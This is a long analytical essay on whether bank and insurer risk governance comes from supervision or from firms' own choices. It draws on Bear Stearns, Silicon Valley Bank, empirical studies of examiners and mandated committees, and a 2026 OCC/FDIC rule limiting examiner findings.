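The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Risk Governance* (2013) came closest of the international reviews to separating these causes. It covered 36 banks and broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients and for themselves). National authorities and firms filled in questionnaires, and supervisors graded the firms they oversaw in seven areas. The reviewers concluded that many of the best practices at these firms were more advanced than national guidance, and suggested that the firms may have been trying to regain the market's confidence rather than to satisfy a regulator. Firms in the regions hardest hit by the crisis had made the most progress, which supports this explanation. Stand-alone risk committees were also common even though some countries didn't require them.

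The firms may still have acted under supervisory pressure, because written guidance is often the last step. The OCC, for example, had been pressing large US banks informally since 2010 but did not formalise its expectations until 2014. A bank in 2012 could have been well ahead of the published text and still behind on what its examiner had asked for. The countries hit hardest by the crisis were also likely to have the most anxious supervisors.

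Comparing practices is more informative. Supervisors had expected banks to have independent internal auditors long before the crisis, and the reviewers found internal audit relatively sound in most places. No country expected those auditors to give a regular opinion on the firm's overall risk governance, and only a few firms' auditors gave one. Since the same departments in the same firms handled both tasks, official demands explain this pattern better than fear of the market does. Those demands didn't come only from prudential supervisors, because securities regulators had also required firms to have audit committees to protect investors from false accounts.

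Five years after the crisis, nearly half of the firms still did not meet all the reviewers' criteria for the risk management function, and nearly half fell short on the responsibilities of the risk committee. Almost all had appointed a firm-wide chief risk officer, but only a few had linked risk objectives to staff performance management or required the chief risk officer to prepare a formal opinion on a planned merger. A firm that wants to reassure investors would probably make these choices, because investors can see a new executive and a new committee but can't easily see whether a trader's bonus depends on staying within limits.

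### A committee that Congress made compulsory

Board risk committees allow a sharper test because many banks had one before the law required it and many did not. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 originally required them at listed bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) followed publicly traded US banks from 2003 to 2018 and supplemented the data with long interviews.

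In 2003, 20 percent of the banks above $10 billion had a risk committee. The share was above 45 percent from 2007 and above 90 percent from 2014. Stulz (2021), in a post also called *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, wrote that most of the banks covered by the mandate had a committee before it. In the published data, only 24 of the 61 large banks sampled (39 percent) had one in 2006, before the crisis. Adoption was rising quickly, but Stulz's statement could be true only for a later year or a different group of banks.

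The banks that had a committee in 2006 were larger and more complex, and had less capital relative to their risks. Stulz and colleagues argue that boards were responding to a practical need. A bank that mainly takes deposits and makes loans can judge its risks largely from accounting figures, which its audit committee already checks. A bank that trades derivatives also needs forward-looking estimates such as VaR, which accounting rules don't cover, so someone on the board has to check whether they are reliable. The researchers found only limited evidence for the alternative theory that chief executives who had filled their boards with allies were blocking the creation of committees.

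Smaller banks give a rough idea of what might have happened without the mandate. The law didn't require them to have a risk committee, yet the share with one rose from under 3 percent in 2003 to 54 percent in 2018. Large banks had more need for a committee and had started adopting them earlier, so without the mandate they would probably have passed 54 percent too. If so, the legal requirement explains at most about the last 40 percentage points of adoption at large banks. This estimate is crude because examiners may have encouraged small banks to copy large ones, and some small banks were probably preparing to grow past the threshold. The sample also shrank from 475 banks to 206, and the survivors may have been better organised than those that merged or failed.

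Stulz and colleagues then examined whether the committees were associated with less risk. They first compared large banks that had a committee in 2006 with those that did not, following both groups through 2007 and 2008 and adjusting for differences such as size, capital and complexity. The banks with committees did not have smaller swings in their share prices, smaller losses on their worst days or fewer bad loans, and they earned slightly less on their assets.

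The researchers compared each large bank with itself before and after it created a committee, and with other large banks in the same year, from 2003 to 2018. They treated committees created before 2010 as voluntary and those created in 2010 or later as forced. At banks forced to create a committee, no measure of risk or performance changed significantly. At banks that did so voluntarily, losses on the worst 5 percent of trading days became smaller, but share prices became more volatile overall and shareholder returns fell.

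The benefits were clearer at voluntary adopters whose committee members knew something about risk, measured by earlier experience on risk committees, jobs in corporate finance or a finance-related degree. Non-performing loans were lower by 0.25 percent of assets when half the members had such a background than when none did, a large difference given the 2006 average of 0.5 percent for banks with a committee. Banks with better-qualified committees also earned higher returns for the risk they took. In the 2021 working paper, Stulz and colleagues had reported only that a committee doesn't reduce risk on average. The published version's conclusion that voluntary adopters have lower risk is right about the worst days and the better-qualified committees, but it leaves out the rise in volatility.

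A committee may work only when the board wants it. Or banks with careful directors may both create committees and lend carefully, in which case the committee itself contributes little. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The lack of an effect at banks forced to create committees is also weaker evidence against committees than it seems, because many of those banks' boards had presumably judged that a simple bank didn't need one. Other statistical studies have examined the larger question of whether supervision as a whole lowers risk.

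In 2017 one of the researchers interviewed 19 risk committee chairs, 14 of them at banks, for an average of more than two hours each. Of the twelve who knew some of their committee's history, eight said it was voluntary or older than Dodd-Frank. None said they would give the committee's work back to the audit committee if Congress dropped the mandate. One chair thought that "some of us would have evolved a risk committee" without the law. Chairs are likely to think their own committee useful, but they also know how much work it takes.

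The chairs also estimated that their committees spent about half their meeting time on regulatory matters, such as responding to the last inspection or preparing for the next one. So even where a bank created the committee for its own reasons, supervisors came to set much of its agenda. Stulz and colleagues see this as a drawback because it leaves less time for monitoring, though some of the time spent on regulatory matters must have gone to weaknesses that the bank needed to fix anyway.

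A bank can have a risk committee and a chief risk officer and still fail to stop a bad trade. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out that JPMorgan Chase had both when its London office lost about $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012.

### Companies with no prudential supervisor

If supervision were the main reason that firms manage risk formally, companies outside finance should do much less of it. In an annual survey of executives by NC State University and the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, financial firms have regularly been more likely than average to report a complete, formal process for managing risk across the whole organisation. But the largest organisations and listed companies have tended to report one at least as often as financial firms. Size and outside shareholders therefore seem to explain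 part of what looks like an effect of supervision.

The comparison is loose because some of the large, listed organisations are themselves banks and insurers, and because the respondents, mostly finance chiefs, decide for themselves whether their process is complete. A manufacturer can truthfully report a complete process that consists of an annual list of its main risks, with no binding numerical limits. Listed companies also face legal pressure. The New York Stock Exchange requires their audit committees to discuss how management assesses risk, and since 2010 securities rules have required them to describe the board's role in overseeing risk.

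Board structure shows a larger difference. Stulz and colleagues note that JPMorgan's board has much the same committees as Microsoft's, plus one for risk. Microsoft's board has no committee for its cloud business, although that business is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Directors normally leave such matters to managers or discuss them as a full board.

Some companies outside finance also set numerical limits when their risks resemble a bank's. Oil companies and power utilities that trade energy commonly give their traders VaR limits, although no prudential supervisor examines them. Energy prices change every day, so these companies can estimate a loss and soon learn whether the estimate was accurate. A trader can also lose a great deal of the company's money before managers notice. Companies seem to adopt limits voluntarily when losses are frequent enough to measure and fall mainly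 on the company itself. This reasoning applies much less to a rare disaster that would mostly harm others.

### Insurers had rating agencies to satisfy

Pressure from credit rating agencies is an obvious alternative explanation for insurers' controls. In 2005 Standard & Poor's began scoring insurers' enterprise risk management as a separate part of their credit ratings, and A.M. Best, which specialises in insurance, also took it into account. The US model act on Own Risk and Solvency Assessments (ORSAs) dates from 2012 and took effect in 2015, and the EU's equivalent applied from 2016. A large American insurer could therefore have spent ten years preparing its risk limits and models for rating analysts before it had to file an ORSA.

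Many commercial customers and brokers avoid insurers that A.M. Best rates below A-minus, so an insurer that is downgraded can lose its business. Insurers therefore had a strong commercial reason to have a good answer when those analysts asked how they set their risk tolerance, which is roughly what supervisors would later ask.

Insurers also had commercial reasons to set a numerical limit on catastrophe risk, including their own losses and pressure from reinsurers and rating agencies. Private firms were already selling computer models of hurricane losses when Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, but many insurers relied on past claims, which included few storms that severe. Andrew bankrupted several of them. The survivors began to use the models much more widely, partly because reinsurers, which insure the insurers, wanted better estimates of what they were covering. The rating agency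 A.M. Best later examined whether an insurer could withstand a once-in-a-century storm.

But the rating agencies were working alongside supervisors. From 2005 the UK required insurers to assess their own capital needs, and European officials had been developing Solvency II for years before it applied, so an international insurer would have known what was coming. The agencies' approval was also a poor guarantee of safety. AIG, then the largest US insurer, still had a rating in the AA range in mid-September 2008, days before the government rescued it. When the agencies downgraded it, its trading partners could demand billions of dollars in additional collateral, which made the emergency worse.

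The ORSA probably added less for large, rated insurers than its date suggests, because much of the work inside the report was older. It did create a regular written report, give the supervisor a right to see it, and apply to insurers that had never sought a high rating.

### Investment banks that volunteered for supervision

Between 2004 and 2008, the largest US investment banks were in a somewhat similar position to frontier AI developers now. They were large and important, but no agency had legal authority to supervise each corporate group as a whole. American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* traces the gap to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which did not subject the parent companies of global investment banks to capital, liquidity or leverage requirements. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised only their brokerage subsidiaries.

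In 2004 the SEC filled the gap with a voluntary scheme, the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. Five investment banks joined and came under its direct oversight: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) describes the terms. The firms had to let the SEC inspect their parent companies and any affiliates that had no supervisor of their own. They also had to report regularly on their finances, keep a documented system of risk controls, maintain capital of at least 10 percent of their risk-weighted assets, and hold enough liquidity to survive a year in which nobody would lend to them without collateral.

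In return, a firm's brokerage subsidiary could use mathematical models to calculate its required capital, a method more favourable than the SEC's standard rule. The firms also had reason to join because the EU had decided to place significant restrictions on the European business of foreign financial groups that lacked an acceptable group-wide supervisor. The programme was legally voluntary, but investment banks were under strong commercial pressure to join, since refusing would have meant less favourable capital treatment and restricted access to the European market.

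#### What happened at Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns had invested heavily in mortgages and had about $33 of assets for every dollar of capital. In June 2007, two hedge funds it managed collapsed because of losses on subprime mortgages. During the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that Bear Stearns was running out of cash, and lenders refused to renew even loans backed by good collateral. On 16 March, JPMorgan agreed to buy it, with support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

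Bear Stearns met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements throughout, according to its own data, which the auditors did not recalculate. The SEC put the firm's liquidity at $21 billion in early March, up from $7.6 billion the previous May. But the liquidity requirement assumed that a firm could always borrow against high-quality collateral, though perhaps on worse terms, so meeting it gave Bear Stearns little protection when lenders refused.

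More damagingly, the Inspector General found that SEC staff knew before Bear Stearns joined the programme that its mortgage holdings had been growing for years and exceeded its internal limits. They made no effort to reduce the concentration. They also knew that the firm's risk managers had at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and that its risk department was persistently understaffed and so close to the traders that its independence was in doubt. The firm was slow to review its mortgage models and didn't update them as the market changed.

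SEC staff never assessed how much risk Bear Stearns's directors and senior executives were willing to take, although the Inspector General considered this a necessary part of oversight. The firm exceeded its risk limit for a long time and the SEC knew, but nobody made it either sell mortgages or defend a higher limit. Albert Kyle, the finance professor who advised the audit, found no sign that the staff had required or informally pressed Bear Stearns to raise more capital before March 2008. In his view, they acted as if they had no mandate to do so while the firm's capital ratio was above 10 percent.

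The auditors examined how the SEC supervised Bear Stearns and did not set out to explain the firm's collapse. The Inspector General therefore did not claim that these failures caused it, and the evidence can't establish whether better supervision would have saved the firm.

#### Cox's verdict

On 26 September 2008 the SEC ended the programme. By then Lehman had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Christopher Cox concluded in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that firms' freedom to leave had weakened the programme's perceived mandate and effectiveness.

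Kyle's observation partly supports Cox's explanation. Staff who doubt their authority and know that a firm can withdraw have a reason not to press it too hard. In July Cox had asked Congress for powers that the SEC lacked over the investment banks' parent companies, including the power to gradually restrict a weakening firm's operations and make it sell whole lines of business. But Cox also had an interest in this explanation, because it blamed the law more than his agency's use of the influence it had.

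The SEC's influence was greatest before it admitted a firm. Bear Stearns wanted approval, and SEC staff already knew about its mortgage concentration, so they could have required the firm to reduce it as a condition of entry. Instead, the SEC approved four of the five firms before its staff had finished inspecting them. A firm that left the programme later would have lost its favourable capital treatment and perhaps some of its European business, so a threat to leave would not have been entirely credible.

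The programme was also very small. In mid-2008 it had about 25 people to oversee five global investment banks, and the SEC wanted to increase that to 40. Teams of three monitored each firm, mainly through meetings and informal discussions, whereas US bank supervisors keep permanent teams inside the largest banks. A mandatory programme of that size might also have missed or tolerated a great deal.

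Supervisors with full legal powers did not prevent failures either. The Office of Thrift Supervision had examined Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, under mandatory rules. US authorities closed it on 25 September, the day before Cox's statement, in what remains the largest bank failure in US history. In Britain, supervised banks such as Northern Rock and Royal Bank of Scotland needed rescuing. The Senior Supervisors Group found excessive leverage and reliance on short-term borrowing at US investment banks and also at American and British mortgage banks and some German regional state banks.

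All five investment banks either disappeared as independent firms or became bank holding companies, while most supervised banks survived. This comparison is unfair to the programme, though it seems to favour Cox. Investment banks would have been more exposed to a panic under any supervisor because they depended on lenders who could withdraw their funding overnight, had few insured deposits, and before March 2008 could not ordinarily borrow from the Federal Reserve as banks could.

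The five firms also behaved differently under the SEC's programme. Goldman Sachs began reducing its mortgage exposure in December 2006, after its own daily figures showed a run of losses, while Bear Stearns remained heavily exposed. Both firms were under the same terms, so the difference must have come mostly from inside the firms.

Cox's verdict is therefore broader than this evidence supports. The programme had few staff, set no limit on leverage and did not usually insist on changes, and it failed to make Bear Stearns keep to the firm's own limit. Its voluntary basis probably made the staff more timid, but the record doesn't show that mandatory powers alone would have made them firmer, and such powers were not enough at Washington Mutual.

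### How much credit supervision deserves

Risk measurement is the strongest evidence that firms would have built some controls without supervisors. Banks developed VaR and economic capital because they needed to compare businesses and monitor traders, and energy companies use similar risk limits without a prudential supervisor. Insurers adopted catastrophe models after very large losses. Supervisors spread some of these tools and attached useful conditions, such as regular checks of estimates against results, but they did not invent them.

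Supervision and other official demands mostly explain why banks have independent internal audit, or at least why it is so consistent. Auditors did what authorities had long expected and rarely went further. Practices that directly involve the supervisor, such as filing an ORSA or reporting a serious breach of a limit, also depend on supervision. A firm might prepare the same analysis for itself or for a rating agency, but it would have little reason to send a regulator the unflattering parts.

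Board risk committees, chief risk officers and risk appetite statements have mixed origins. Large and complex banks were already creating risk committees before 2010, and the financial crisis gave many more a reason to do so. The mandate then led most of the remaining large banks to create them. Losses and supervisory pressure arrived together, so it is impossible to say precisely how much each contributed to the adoption of risk appetite statements. Rating agencies and supervisors both contributed to formal risk management at large insurers, and the agencies acted earlier in the United States.

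Supervisors may have done more to maintain these practices than to start them. In 2009 the Senior Supervisors Group worried that firms would let their improvements lapse as memories of the crisis faded and the pressure to earn revenue returned. Large banks still have risk appetite statements and risk committees in 2026, though most of the investors frightened in 2008 have moved on. Continued examination is a plausible reason, but so is habit, and the two are hard to separate because there is no comparable group of large banks whose supervisors stopped examining these practices.

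The evidence is weakest on whether firms obey a limit when doing so costs them money. Two firms interviewed by the Senior Supervisors Group gave up business before the crisis because of principles they had written themselves. Bear Stearns exceeded its own mortgage limit with a supervisor's knowledge. In these cases the firm's leaders mattered more than whether it had a supervisor, and a supervisor could have changed the outcome at Bear Stearns only by insisting that it keep to the limit.

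## Do supervision and mandated controls reduce risk, or only add paperwork?

Cases such as Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual show that supervision can fail, but not how often it works, because the public doesn't hear about it when an examiner talks a bank out of a dangerous loan. Economists have therefore compared banks that received more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to their own condition. The results are fairly encouraging about examiners but much less encouraging about legally required committees and officers.

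### Thrifts that lost their examiners

The cleanest test of whether supervision reduces risk came from an office move in 1983. Regional offices of the Federal Home Loan Bank system then supervised American thrifts, which took savings deposits and mostly made home loans. When the office responsible for Texas and four nearby states had to move from Little Rock to Dallas, most of its supervisors resigned rather than go. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 employees left, and the two remaining field agents had to monitor almost 500 thrifts.

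Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, used the move to measure the effect of examiners. They compared these thrifts with others that followed the same regulations but kept their examiners. The thrifts that lost theirs made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital, which absorbs losses poorly. They were also more likely to fail. Their failures cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

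Texas also had an oil bust that decade, which could have caused many of the failures by itself. But in a 2018 draft, Kandrac and Schlusche found none of these patterns at otherwise similar lenders with a different supervisor, which an oil bust should also have hurt. The timing also suggests that the examiners made a difference. In 1986 the national chairman sent 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for a six-week campaign, according to a presentation by Kandrac and Schlusche. In their 2017 version, they found that the extra risk-taking stopped after these outsiders arrived.

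So examiners can restrain risk even when the rules stay the same. The effect was probably larger than it would be at healthy banks. High interest rates had wiped out much of the thrifts' capital, so many owners had little left to lose, and insured depositors had no reason to withdraw their money. The change in supervision was also extreme, so the study is more informative about removing nearly all supervision than about adding a few examiners to a well-staffed agency.

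### Closer attention and stricter examiners

Smaller differences in supervision also seem to matter. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, through twelve regional Reserve Banks. Each focuses on the largest firms in its district, so a firm with $20 billion in assets might be a priority in one district but not in another.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares banks that were among the largest in their districts with similar banks that weren't. The top-ranked banks received more attention from supervisors. They held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, yet they didn't grow more slowly or earn less. That last result counts against the view that closer supervision mainly costs banks money. The comparison is imperfect because being one of the biggest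 banks in a region could make managers more cautious for other reasons, such as their local reputation.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared federal and state examiners who rated the same US banks. Federal and state agencies take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so a bank can't choose which one comes next. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital relative to their risks. States with more lenient examiners had higher rates of bank failure.

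The first of these results is convincing because the rotation changes the examiner while the bank stays the same. The evidence for a link to failures is weaker because it comes from comparing states that differ in many other ways. A bank that reports more bad loans under a strict examiner may also have stopped hiding losses rather than started lending badly.

*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2021) supports that interpretation. It studied inspections that the Bank of Italy assigned partly at random. Inspected banks became more likely to admit that a loan had gone bad. They temporarily lent less, but they cut lending to struggling companies and increased new lending to healthy ones. The researchers traced part of the effect to changes in the banks' leadership.

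In Portugal, supervisors inspected the loan books of the largest banks after the country's 2011 bailout. Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues found in *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (2020) that an inspected bank became about a fifth less likely to refinance "zombie" companies, which survive only because lenders keep extending their loans. A bank that refinances a zombie avoids recording a loss today but risks a larger one later. Its accounts can look healthy in the meantime, so a supervisor who only reads the quarterly return may never discover the bad loans.

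In *Supervising Failing Banks* (2025), Correia, Luck and Verner found that US supervisors had anticipated most bank failures. Stricter supervision around the 2008 crisis made weak banks recognise more losses, pay smaller dividends and close sooner. Some of the benefit of supervision therefore comes from limiting the damage at banks that are going to fail anyway.

### Committees and risk officers

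The best-known evidence for internal controls is Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They scored the strength of risk controls at about seventy of the largest listed US bank holding companies. A company scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive with a salary close to the chief executive's, and if its board's risk committee had experienced members and met often. Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller losses on their worst trading days during it. From 1995 to 2010, companies with higher scores in one year also tended to have smaller extreme losses and higher profits in the next.

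These firms mostly chose their own arrangements. A chief executive who pays the risk officer well and listens to objections probably runs a careful bank in other respects. The study is therefore good evidence that strong risk functions are associated with lower risk, but much weaker evidence that requiring a risk function by law would reduce risk at a careless bank.

In *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues tested the Dodd-Frank rules that required a board risk committee at banks with more than $10 billion of assets and a chief risk officer at banks with more than $50 billion. They tracked banks that had to make these changes and banks that already complied, and compared banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. They found no evidence that either requirement reduced risk. Stulz and colleagues likewise found no significant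 change at banks that the law forced to create a committee.

Two studies found no effect, which is hard to dismiss, but both mainly cover banks that had seen no need for the change. Few banks are close to the thresholds, so the studies could also have missed a modest benefit. They don't rule out that the requirements helped at the largest firms, almost all of which had a committee anyway.

A 2018 US law exempted many large banks from the strictest rules introduced after the financial crisis. In *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022) followed 91 bank holding companies from 2015 to early 2020 and found that the large banks that benefited took more risk, became more profitable and spent less on compliance. The study offers support to both sides of the argument over paperwork, because the old rules evidently cost money and also held risk down. However, it can't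 isolate the effect of paperwork, because the law also relaxed stress tests and other financial requirements.

The evidence on insurers is thinner and mostly concerns voluntary programmes. Hoyt and Liebenberg, in *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (2011), found that among 117 listed US insurers, those with a firm-wide risk management programme had a market value roughly 20 percent higher than the rest. Eckles, Hoyt and Miller (2014) found that insurers' share prices became less volatile after they adopted one. Better-run insurers may have adopted these programmes first, which would explain some of both results. Researchers could run a better test by comparing companies above and below the premium threshold in the American ORSA requirement, before and after 2015.

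### Why an examination and a required document can have different effects

A bank usually knows more about its loans than outsiders do, and its managers may prefer to keep it that way. An examiner who checks fifty loan files at random can discover that the bank has kept extending a loan to a builder who stopped paying two years ago. The bank then has to record the loss. The Italian and Portuguese studies measured this kind of supervision.

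A law that requires a committee doesn't produce new information on its own. The bank can comply by appointing three existing directors, scheduling four meetings a year and receiving the reports that managers already write. The committee gives directors a place to ask about the builder, but if they don't want to know, the law only adds paperwork.

The examiner can also decide how much to demand from each bank, pressing a fast-growing property lender and leaving a conservative one alone. A written requirement is the same for every bank above the threshold, so it will burden the conservative bank and may still fail to restrain the fast-growing one.

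But examiners need documents to work from. The written limit gave the SEC's staff Bear Stearns's own figure to insist on, when otherwise they would have had only an opinion that the firm owned too many mortgages. A requirement to write down limits could therefore have a substantial effect where examiners are persistent and no measurable effect where they are passive. The studies of Dodd-Frank compared banks with and without a committee, so they couldn't test whether mandated controls and supervision work together.

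### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had written limits and regular examinations, and it still collapsed in two days. It took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and their investors. Its parent company's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, and much of the new money went into long-term, fixed-rate bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and the start-ups began withdrawing cash. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw about $100 billion more when regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

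Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in April 2023. It found that the bank had repeatedly breached its own limit on long-run losses from interest rate changes since 2017. In April 2022, management responded to a breach by changing a model assumption, without reducing the bank's actual risk. The new assumption was that customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer, which made those deposits look more valuable when rates rose and so reduced the modeled loss. This assumption had little support, because much of the money had arrived recently and the bank had no record of how those customers behaved when rates rose.

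Management also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against higher interest rates. The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022.

Examiners had noticed many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it failed. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Six of them, from late 2021, concerned how it managed liquidity, and three from May 2022 concerned the board's oversight, the risk function and internal audit. Yet examiners had rated the bank's management satisfactory until August 2022, and they didn't issue a finding on its interest-rate modelling until that November. They were still preparing a lower rating for interest-rate risk when the bank failed.

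Barr blamed the bank's managers first, but he also criticised the Federal Reserve. He said supervisors were slow to see how serious the problems were and too slow to make the bank fix them once they did. He thought looser rules after 2018 had contributed, along with a change in supervisory culture that left staff feeling they needed more evidence before acting.

Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Jeremy Newell told a House subcommittee in 2023 that modern supervision was "overwhelmingly focused on examining processes" instead of a bank's financial condition, and the OCC now cites his testimony in support of its reforms. On this view, examiners spent 2021 and 2022 writing about governance while the bank's published accounts showed its exposure to interest rates.

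Newell's criticism has some force, since an examiner with 31 findings to follow can lose sight of the one that matters. But process and financial condition can't be separated on the most important point, the bank's exposure. Its model understated that exposure because managers had changed an assumption without good reason, and nobody with enough authority stopped them. An examiner who ignored the process would have read the model's new, lower figure and might have been reassured. Someone needed to restore the old assumption and then make the bank sell bonds or buy hedges, and the examiners did neither in time.

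### Ten years of trying to add up the risks

The Basel Committee's principles on risk data are a test of whether supervisors can get banks to do expensive work that nobody disputes is needed. In 2008 several large banks needed days or weeks to work out how much they stood to lose if a trading partner such as Lehman Brothers failed, because each division kept its own records. In January 2013 the Committee published principles, known as BCBS 239, on how banks should combine and report such data, and it expected the largest international banks to comply by January 2016.

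In a November 2023 progress report, almost eight years after the deadline, the Committee found that only two of the 31 banks assessed complied fully with every principle. It also found no principle that all 31 had fully put into practice.

These figures look worse than they are. A bank can fall short of full compliance and still have much better data than in 2008, and supervisors tend to raise their standards for data over time. Banks that grew by merger also have dozens of old systems they can't switch off while customers are using them. Citigroup has spent billions on the problem under formal orders and hasn't finished.

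Even so, almost eight years is a long delay, and most of the banks faced no public order like Citigroup's. A bank can write a data quality policy in a few weeks, but rebuilding the underlying systems takes years and brings no return that shareholders can easily see. It isn't surprising that the policies came first where supervisors asked for both. The delay also suggests that banks wouldn't have done this work faster on their own, since they were free to do it sooner.

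### The rule of August 2026

On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted a rule that limits what examiners can demand. It took effect on 2 November. The agencies want examiners to focus on financial risks that could seriously damage a bank and spend less time on policies and documentation.

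The text in the Federal Register (2026) separates three kinds of criticism:

| | What the examiner must establish | What the bank faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisory observation | The bank could improve its policies, practices or operations | No duty to act or to tell the board |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | An imprudent practice that has caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to, or that poses a material risk to the deposit insurance fund; or an actual violation of banking law | A duty to correct the problem |
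| Unsafe or unsound practice | An imprudent practice that has caused material financial harm, or is likely to if it continues, or is likely to present a material risk to the fund | A possible order, fine or loss of deposit insurance |

"Material financial harm" means losses or other damage to a bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. As Mondaq points out, examiners rate banks on these five areas and on management, which the definition omits. A poorly run risk department therefore counts only if the examiner can connect it to one of the five areas.

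The agencies declined to put a number on "likely" or "material". They had asked for views on a probability threshold such as 10 or 51 percent, but decided that nobody could estimate future harm so precisely. Examiners must instead support their conclusions with "objective facts and sound reasoning". The threshold for material harm also falls as a bank gets larger or riskier, so examiners may object to something at a complex bank that they would accept at a small one.

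Violations of law normally justify an MRA only if they are substantive. The agencies listed violations that form a pattern, do more than minimal harm to customers or the bank, require more than minimal repayments, or involve misconduct by insiders. They can still tell a bank to correct a lesser violation. The Paypers reports that the OCC has separately proposed adding a distinction between substantive and technical violations to its regulations.

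The OCC issued its heightened standards, which cover risk appetite, as guidelines, and failing to follow a guideline doesn't count as a violation. An examiner who finds that a large national bank has no proper risk appetite statement therefore can't write an MRA on that ground alone. The examiner would have to explain how the lack of one could reasonably lead to material financial harm. The OCC should still be able to demand a compliance plan under its separate power in Section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act.

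The rule also makes it harder for the agencies to move from a private finding to a public order. The agencies state that a bank's failure to correct an MRA is not by itself an unsafe or unsound practice. If a bank ignores a finding, the agency has to show that the underlying problem meets the higher standard, or find another legal ground, before it can issue an order.

Under the change, the examiner of the invented national bank that breached its limit on interest-rate losses could probably still write an MRA about the untested deposit estimate, because a foreseeable rise in rates would have cost the bank 13 percent of its capital, and the loss could be larger if the estimate was wrong. An MRA about the missing instruction on warnings would be harder to justify, because by then the bank had bought a hedge and was back within its limit. Unless she could treat the two weaknesses as one problem,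 she might have to make the missing instruction an observation, which the bank could ignore.

Under the OCC's revised manual, according to Mondaq, examiners should also close an MRA once the bank has made the correction and someone has checked that it works, without waiting to see whether it lasts. The agencies argue that leaving findings open after a repair distracts directors and inflates the number of open findings. That complaint is reasonable, but some controls work when tested and lapse a year later, and an examiner who has already closed the finding may not notice.

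The Federal Reserve isn't covered by the rule but is moving in the same direction. National Law Review reports that the Fed has been reviewing every open safety-and-soundness finding since February 2026 and will close or downgrade those that don't fit its new approach. In March the OCC also withdrew its recovery planning guidelines, which required banks with at least $100 billion of assets to plan how they would restore themselves after severe losses. The head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, said such planning did little to help banks get through financial stress, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC rescinds recovery standards for larger banks* (2026).

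### The argument over process

The agencies received 36 comments on the proposed rule. Supporters wrote that a high share of findings concerned nonfinancial matters and that bank employees were spending more and more time satisfying examiners. One argued that regulators should have proposed public rules instead of making policy through private demands on individual banks. A bank can contest a public rule in court but has little chance of contesting a confidential finding from an examiner who will return next year. Supporters also expected a written standard to make appeals easier.

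Opponents argued that examiners would now often act too late to prevent serious harm, because an agency could issue an order only when that harm was already likely. They preferred a standard such as "reasonably foreseeable" harm. They pointed out that the definition Congress relied on in 1966 referred to the "possible consequences" of a practice, which is a much lower standard than likely harm.

The difference is clearer for rare disasters. Suppose a bank runs a risk with a 2 percent chance each year of destroying it. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. Few supervisors would want to ignore that risk, even though few people would call it "likely". The agencies partly address this by setting no fixed period over which harm must be likely and saying that the right period depends partly on how bad the harm would be. They also said that "reasonably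 foreseeable" conditions, the standard for an MRA, can include outcomes that are not the most probable. An examiner could therefore write a finding about the risk, but might struggle to obtain an order if the bank refused to act.

Commenters also disagreed about whether weak procedures predict financial trouble. The agencies rejected the claim that policies and procedures can be leading indicators, saying that commenters hadn't demonstrated the link and that it didn't match the agencies' experience. They didn't publish data from that experience. Ellul and Yerramilli's results do suggest a link, at least for the strength of the risk function, though not for the quality of written policies. Nobody seems to have tested whether banks with many procedural findings later lose more money, and the agencies hold the confidential records needed to test it.

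The agencies also claim that their MRA standard could have dealt with the risks that brought down Silicon Valley Bank. They write that a considerable rise in interest rates was foreseeable throughout 2022, so an examiner could have issued a finding on the bank's exposure. That seems right, but examiners at the Federal Reserve already had that power under a looser standard and didn't use it until November, partly because, according to Barr, they felt they needed more evidence. A rule requiring examiners to justify each finding by its effect on the bank's finances might lead them to look at interest rates sooner, but it might equally lead a hesitant examiner to wait for another quarter's figures.

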